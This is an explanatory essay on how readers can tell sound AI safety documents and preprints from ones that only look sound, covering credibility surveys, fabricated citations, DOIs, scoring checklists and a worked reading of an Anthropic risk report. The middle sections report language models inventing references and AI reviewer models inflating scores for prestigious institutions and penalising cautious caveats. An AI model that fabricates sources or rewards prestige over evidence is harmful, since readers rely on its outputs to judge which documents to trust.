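Version 2.2 of Anthropic's voluntary policy set out plans for security audits, including independent testing by well-known experts. Version 3.0 dropped these plans with no indication of where they had gone. Zhu found a shorter passage in the July version of the compliance framework, which says that Anthropic regularly tests its security controls and has them independently reviewed. If that passage was already there in February, Anthropic had moved a reduced version of the commitment from one document to the other. If Anthropic added it later, neither framework contained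 the commitment for a time. Readers can't check which happened because Anthropic has withdrawn the versions that would show it.

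## Can readers tell sound documents from ones that only look sound?

A reader who cannot get an old version of a document, or has no time to compare the two, has to judge the current one largely by how it looks. Several teams have studied how people do this with scientific preprints, which also reach readers without peer review. None of the studies described here used AI safety documents, so they are only indirect evidence about how people judge those.

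### What researchers say they look for

Soderberg, Errington and Nosek (2020), in *Credibility of preprints*, surveyed 3,759 researchers in spring 2019. Respondents rated how important 19 pieces of information would be for judging a preprint. A majority rated eight of them very or extremely important. Seven of these concerned openness, such as links to data and analysis plans, or independent verification, such as whether another group had reproduced the results, and the eighth was conflicts of interest. Respondents gave less weight to who the authors were and what their peers thought. Most considered anonymous comments and simple endorsements slightly important at best.

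Researchers in different fields ranked the items in much the same order, but preprint sites did not display much of the information they wanted. Of the eight sites the team checked, none displayed more than seven of the 19 items.

The survey measured what researchers say matters to them, so it doesn't show how well they judge documents. Someone can sincerely rate open data as essential and never look at the data. Prestige can also sway people more than they would admit, as it did the finance referees in Huber and colleagues' experiment. The respondents were volunteers, about 70% of whom already favoured preprints, and the sceptics among them cared more about authors and peer review. The survey came from the Center for Open Science, which hosts preprints and promotes badges for open data, so the Center had an interest in the results, though it did publish its data.

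### What other readers make of a preprint

Non-scientists often don't know what a preprint is. *Caution, Preprint!* (Wingen, Berkessel and Dohle, 2022) tested whether a short explanation would help. In four of its five experiments, participants rated the credibility of the same five social science findings from 1 to 7. Some participants read that the findings came from peer-reviewed articles, and others read that they came from preprints.

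| Participants | What the preprint group learned about peer review | Average rating as reviewed articles | Average rating as preprints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 204 people in Germany | Nothing | 4.24 | 4.09 |
| 466 people in the US | Nothing | 4.73 | 4.58 |
| 113 students in Germany | A paragraph on peer review and preprints | 4.15 | 3.67 |
| 727 people in the US, in four groups | Only that preprints are not peer reviewed | 4.65 | 4.42 |
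| | Three sentences, supposedly from the authors | 4.65 | 4.39 |
| | The same three sentences from an outside source | 4.65 | 4.31 |

The gaps in the first two rows could easily be due to chance, but the others are statistically significant. Wingen and colleagues recommend adding the three sentences to preprints. Authors rarely include anything similar. In a sample of 200 preprints, they mentioned the lack of peer review in only 31.

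Readers can trust every preprint a little less without being able to spot the bad ones. All five findings had in fact appeared in *Nature* or *Science*, but a large replication project in 2018 had failed to reproduce two of them, one on analytical thinking and religious disbelief and the other on poverty and attention. Wingen and colleagues averaged each person's five ratings, so we can't tell from their main result whether participants were more suspicious of those two.

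In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully* (2020), Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers asked 233 people without a psychology doctorate to predict whether 27 findings had been replicated. Participants were right 59% of the time from a plain description and 67% when they also learned how strong the original evidence was, compared with about 50% for guessing. Readers therefore have some ability to tell sound work from unsound, and information about the evidence improves it. But everyday experience of people probably helped participants judge these findings, and it would help much less with a claim that a model cannot automate AI research.

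Many readers can't accurately define "preprint", and explaining the term doesn't always help. *Public understanding of preprints* (Fleerackers, Ratcliff and colleagues, 2024) draws on 1,702 definitions of the word. About 28% of students and 10% of the general public gave a technically accurate one. Some people confused preprints with reprints, and one student trusted them more because they had "gone through multiple sets of eyes". A news story that explained the term improved the students' definitions but not the public's. *Using Preprint Sources in Science News* (Ratcliff, Fleerackers and colleagues, 2025), a later experiment, found that describing a COVID-19 study as a preprint had no overall effect on how credible readers found the story or the scientists.

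These results look weaker than those of Wingen and colleagues partly because the teams included different people in their analyses. In the last experiment in the table, about 30% of recruits failed a comprehension test, even after a second chance to read the text, and were excluded. The explanation worked on people who had understood it. A developer that wants readers to know that nobody outside the company has checked its system card would need to say so prominently and plainly.

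### What AI can imitate in minutes

Until recently, it took expertise and a lot of time to write a convincing technical paper, and this kept out many unreliable ones. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, argues that AI has made such papers much cheaper to write without making them comparably cheaper to check. If N is the number of documents, c the work needed to check one, and K the total work that a field's experts can spare, then checking keeps up only while

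N × c ≤ K

arXiv received 26.8% more papers in January to August 2026 than a year earlier, according to Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*. If the total time for checking stayed the same, each paper would get about 21% less of it.

Better AI will not necessarily restore the balance between producing documents and checking them. Ma points out that careless or dishonest authors can use whatever system is cheapest, and that each new document needs its own check. AI can also imitate most of the signals that readers rely on instead of checking. Someone could ask a model for a forty-page safety framework from a nonexistent institute and post it the same morning.

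| Signal | What AI can supply in minutes | What a forger would find much harder to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Version history | A changelog for versions that never existed | Copies that an archive saved at the time |
| Hash | A genuine hash of the new file | A record of that hash from an earlier date, in someone else's hands |
| Open licence | The standard wording | Nothing, since a licence needs no outside help |
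| References | A long and tidy list | Real works that support the claims |
| Named authors | Invented biographies, or real people's names | Confirmation from the people named |
| Outside review | An invented report or quotation | The same report on the reviewer's own website |

Almost everything in the last column depends on somebody other than the publisher. Readers should therefore check a signal at its source, for example by finding a review on the reviewer's website instead of relying on a quotation in the document. Signals that appear only inside the document have become more common in unsound documents, closer to the 85% in the earlier example. But an honest new institute won't have archived versions or outside reviews in its first month either, so their absence is a weak reason for suspicion.

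### References to studies that do not exist

A list of references looks like evidence that the author has read the literature, but AI models sometimes make up references, usually called hallucinated citations, and some authors don't check them.

*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) describes a study in *The Lancet* by Topaz and colleagues, who examined about 2.5 million biomedical papers. They found that about one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference in 2023. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026, about ten times the 2023 rate. The researchers could not show that AI had produced all the fabricated references. Some may have come from deliberate manipulation or from paper mills, businesses that sell fake research.

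Even at the latest rate, the study found no fabricated references in more than 99% of the papers. A reference list with no detected fabrications is therefore almost no evidence that a paper is sound. A single invented source is a strong warning, though, because it means nobody checked at least that part of the text.

Peer review does not reliably catch hallucinated references. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found nearly 300 papers with such references at three leading conferences on language technology in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent conference. According to *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), screening stops a disproportionate number of these manuscripts, but most hallucinated citations still enter the scholarly record. These citations also tend to credit established scholars, which makes a fake reference list look more respectable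 than it would with random names.

Consulting firms and governments have had the same problem. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, writes that Deloitte cited several fake studies, attributed to real researchers, in a report on a Canadian province's shortage of nurses and doctors. Hale (2026), in *A major KPMG report on AI*, describes the firm's report as full of AI hallucinations. In September 2026 a US court ruled against the Department of Health and Human Services over its calls for grant applications. Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026) accuses the department of citing some studies that did not exist and misrepresenting others.

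To check a citation, a reader has to open the study and look for the cited result. Looking up the author would not have been enough in the Deloitte case, and finding the study would not have been enough in the case of alleged misrepresentation. Software can quickly check whether a study exists, but it makes mistakes. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17% of the references in a set of AI survey papers were "phantom" citations. A second audit, which used the papers' source files, put the rate of fabricated references at about 0.14% and attributed the first figure to errors in extracting and classifying the references. Anyone who relied on the first version would have overestimated the rate by a factor of about 120.

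### What a DOI shows

Many papers and reports carry a DOI (digital object identifier), a permanent code that leads to a document's record even if the document's web address changes. Academic journals use DOIs, so a reader could easily take one as a sign of academic approval.

Repositories also issue DOIs. Zenodo, a free repository run by the physics laboratory CERN, gives one to anything a registered user publishes there, without peer review. arXiv assigns one to each of its papers. The imaginary safety framework could therefore get a real DOI the same day.

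A DOI still helps establish which text someone cited. Zenodo gives every version its own DOI, plus one that always leads to the latest version. But a version's DOI keeps working after the author has changed their mind. For example, the materials behind the mistaken 17% figure are still available under one DOI, and the corrected materials are under another. A reader who follows the old link will only learn that those materials are out of date from a notice by the authors or from the newer paper.

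A DOI in a list of references also needs checking, because an invented reference can include a real paper's DOI. Readers can do this by following the link and comparing the title and authors with those in the reference.

### Asking an AI model to judge a document

A reader without the time or expertise to assess a report might ask an AI model whether it is any good. In *When AI reviews science*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how far irrelevant features can sway the answer. They took 100 papers submitted to the ICLR conference, ranging from rejected to the most highly rated, and removed author information. They then had GPT 5.1 and Gemini 2.5 score each paper from 0 to 10.

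In one test, the researchers added a sentence to the models' instructions saying where the paper came from. Mentioning a world-leading laboratory raised the average score by 0.25, and mentioning a lesser-known institution lowered it by 0.72, though the papers were otherwise identical. An unknown institute with a sound report would lose much more from this bias than a famous company would gain.

In another test, the researchers reworded each paper's main claims. Cautious wording lowered scores by 0.39 points on average, and both models also scored bold wording slightly lower than the original. The penalty for caution matters especially for safety documents, because an honest account of a test for dangerous abilities has to include what the test could have missed. A developer might get a better score from an AI reader by deleting those caveats, even though this would make the report worse.

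Both models are now more than a generation old, and current ones may be less biased. A reader can reduce the effect of prestige by removing names and logos before giving a model the document, though the model may still recognise a well-known company's policy from the wording. Asking a model for something specific is probably safer than asking for an overall score. For example, Bianchi and colleagues' error checker looked for faults such as wrong formulas, which a person could then verify.

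### Checklists and scores

Several teams have tried to turn careful reading into a procedure. Turoman, Heyard and colleagues (2024), in *Using an expert survey and user feedback to construct PRECHECK*, wrote a checklist for students and science journalists. It covers the research question, the type of study, transparency and integrity, and limitations. Each part has quick questions and deeper ones that require some thought. For data sharing, a quick question is whether the authors mention it, and a deeper one is whether readers can get the data.

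The team tried the checklist on three preprints that became milestones of COVID-19 research and three that their authors or the preprint sites later retracted. In the final version, both groups did well on the quick questions, and only the deeper questions separated them clearly. The quick questions had separated the groups better in an earlier draft, perhaps partly because they asked whether the data were accessible as well as mentioned, and any author can mention data.

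Turoman and colleagues tested their checklist on six preprints, which are too few to validate it, and the testers had already worked with the same six, sorted by quality, in the first round. The checklist was also designed for research on human subjects. Its questions about limitations and access to data would suit a system card, but those about control groups mostly would not.

Other researchers give documents a numerical score. Esposito, Li and colleagues (2025) reviewed work on software design in *Generative AI for Software Architecture*. To choose which blog posts, company papers and other "grey literature" to include, they adapted a scheme by Garousi and colleagues with fifteen questions, each worth up to one point.

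| Criterion | What the assessor asks |
|---|---|
| Authority (4 questions) | Is the organisation reputable? Does the author belong to a reputable one, have earlier publications and do a relevant job? |
| Method (3) | Does the text have a clear aim, good references and a specific question? |
| Objectivity (4) | Is it balanced, objective and free of vested interests? Do the data support the conclusions? |
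| Date (1) | Is there a clear date? |
| Related sources (1) | Does the text link to or discuss the main ones? |
| Novelty (1) | Does it add something? |
| Outlet (1) | Is it a white paper, book or government report (high), a news article or video (middle), or a blog post or tweet (low)? |

The team averaged the scores and rejected anything below 0.5. With equal weights, an AI-written white paper from an unknown institute could score zero for authority and full marks for everything else, which comes to 11/15, or 0.73. If the assessor then found that the references were fake and that the data did not support the conclusions, the score would fall to 9/15, or 0.60, and the paper would still pass. A sensible assessor would reject it anyway, so the scheme should treat some failures as disqualifying instead of averaging them with the other scores. In the actual review, all nine grey sources that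 were scored passed.

Another problem with scoring by outlet is that it extends a publisher's reputation to every text it issues. If a well-known firm published an unknown author's blog post as a white paper by one of its staff, the same words could gain three points out of fifteen, or 0.20. The Deloitte and KPMG reports would have received full marks for both organisation and outlet.

For someone choosing what to read, a document's publisher is a reasonable first clue to its quality. Some publishers employ editors and fact-checkers, and a large firm has more to lose from an embarrassing mistake than an anonymous blogger. Once a reader has examined the evidence in the text, the publisher's name should count for much less.

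The scoring weights also suit software design better than AI safety. A vested interest lowers a document's score by at most one point, the same as a missing date, which is far too little for a company's report on the risks of its own product.

### A worked reading of one risk report

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is a good document to practise on because it makes a specific claim, that AI had sped up the company's research by less than a factor of two. A doubling in the pace of AI progress could have meant that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold for automated research.

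A good first step is to download the report from Anthropic's own website rather than from a news article or forum post, because that copy is the text the company currently stands behind. Checking whether the file has changed since August requires a copy or hash that someone saved at the time. The public file also omits parts of the report, and Anthropic has a private version with fewer redactions.

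The February risk report is the obvious earlier version to compare it with. Anthropic rewrote the threshold for automated research between the two reports, in April and again in July. The reports' conclusions about automated research therefore rest on different thresholds, and a reader who compared only the conclusions could mistake a change in the threshold for a change in the models. Readers can see what changed from the published versions of the policy, but they can't tell from them whether Anthropic would have chosen the same new wording if its models had been further from the old threshold.

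Anthropic wrote and approved the report, so the company is clearly responsible for its contents. It also has a reason to prefer a figure below two, since crossing that threshold could oblige it to commission a full outside review. That incentive is not evidence that anyone adjusted the figure.

The next step is to trace the claim to its evidence, but a reader of the public version soon gets stuck. "Less than a factor of two" could mean a speed-up of 1.2 or 1.97, and the difference matters a great deal. Brinsa's account of the private version shows how narrow the margin was, but outsiders can't see the evidence behind the estimate, so they can't tell whether it is right.

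Ma proposes making this step easier by having authors publish a "blueprint" with each paper, a diagram that links every claim to its evidence and assumptions. In a risk report, it could show which links the company had redacted. AI could also draw a convincing blueprint for a bad argument, but a reader could check one link at a time without reconstructing the whole argument. The idea is still a prototype.

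Finally, the reader should look for outside criticism or an attempt to repeat the work. METR's review provides criticism, including its view that the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's later assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models is not a replication, because it measured improvement from all causes, and METR could only guess how much of the acceleration came from AI.

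After these steps, a journalist could accurately write that Anthropic put the speed-up below two and that METR considered "roughly two" a more informative description. The evidence would not justify stating as fact that the speed-up was below two.
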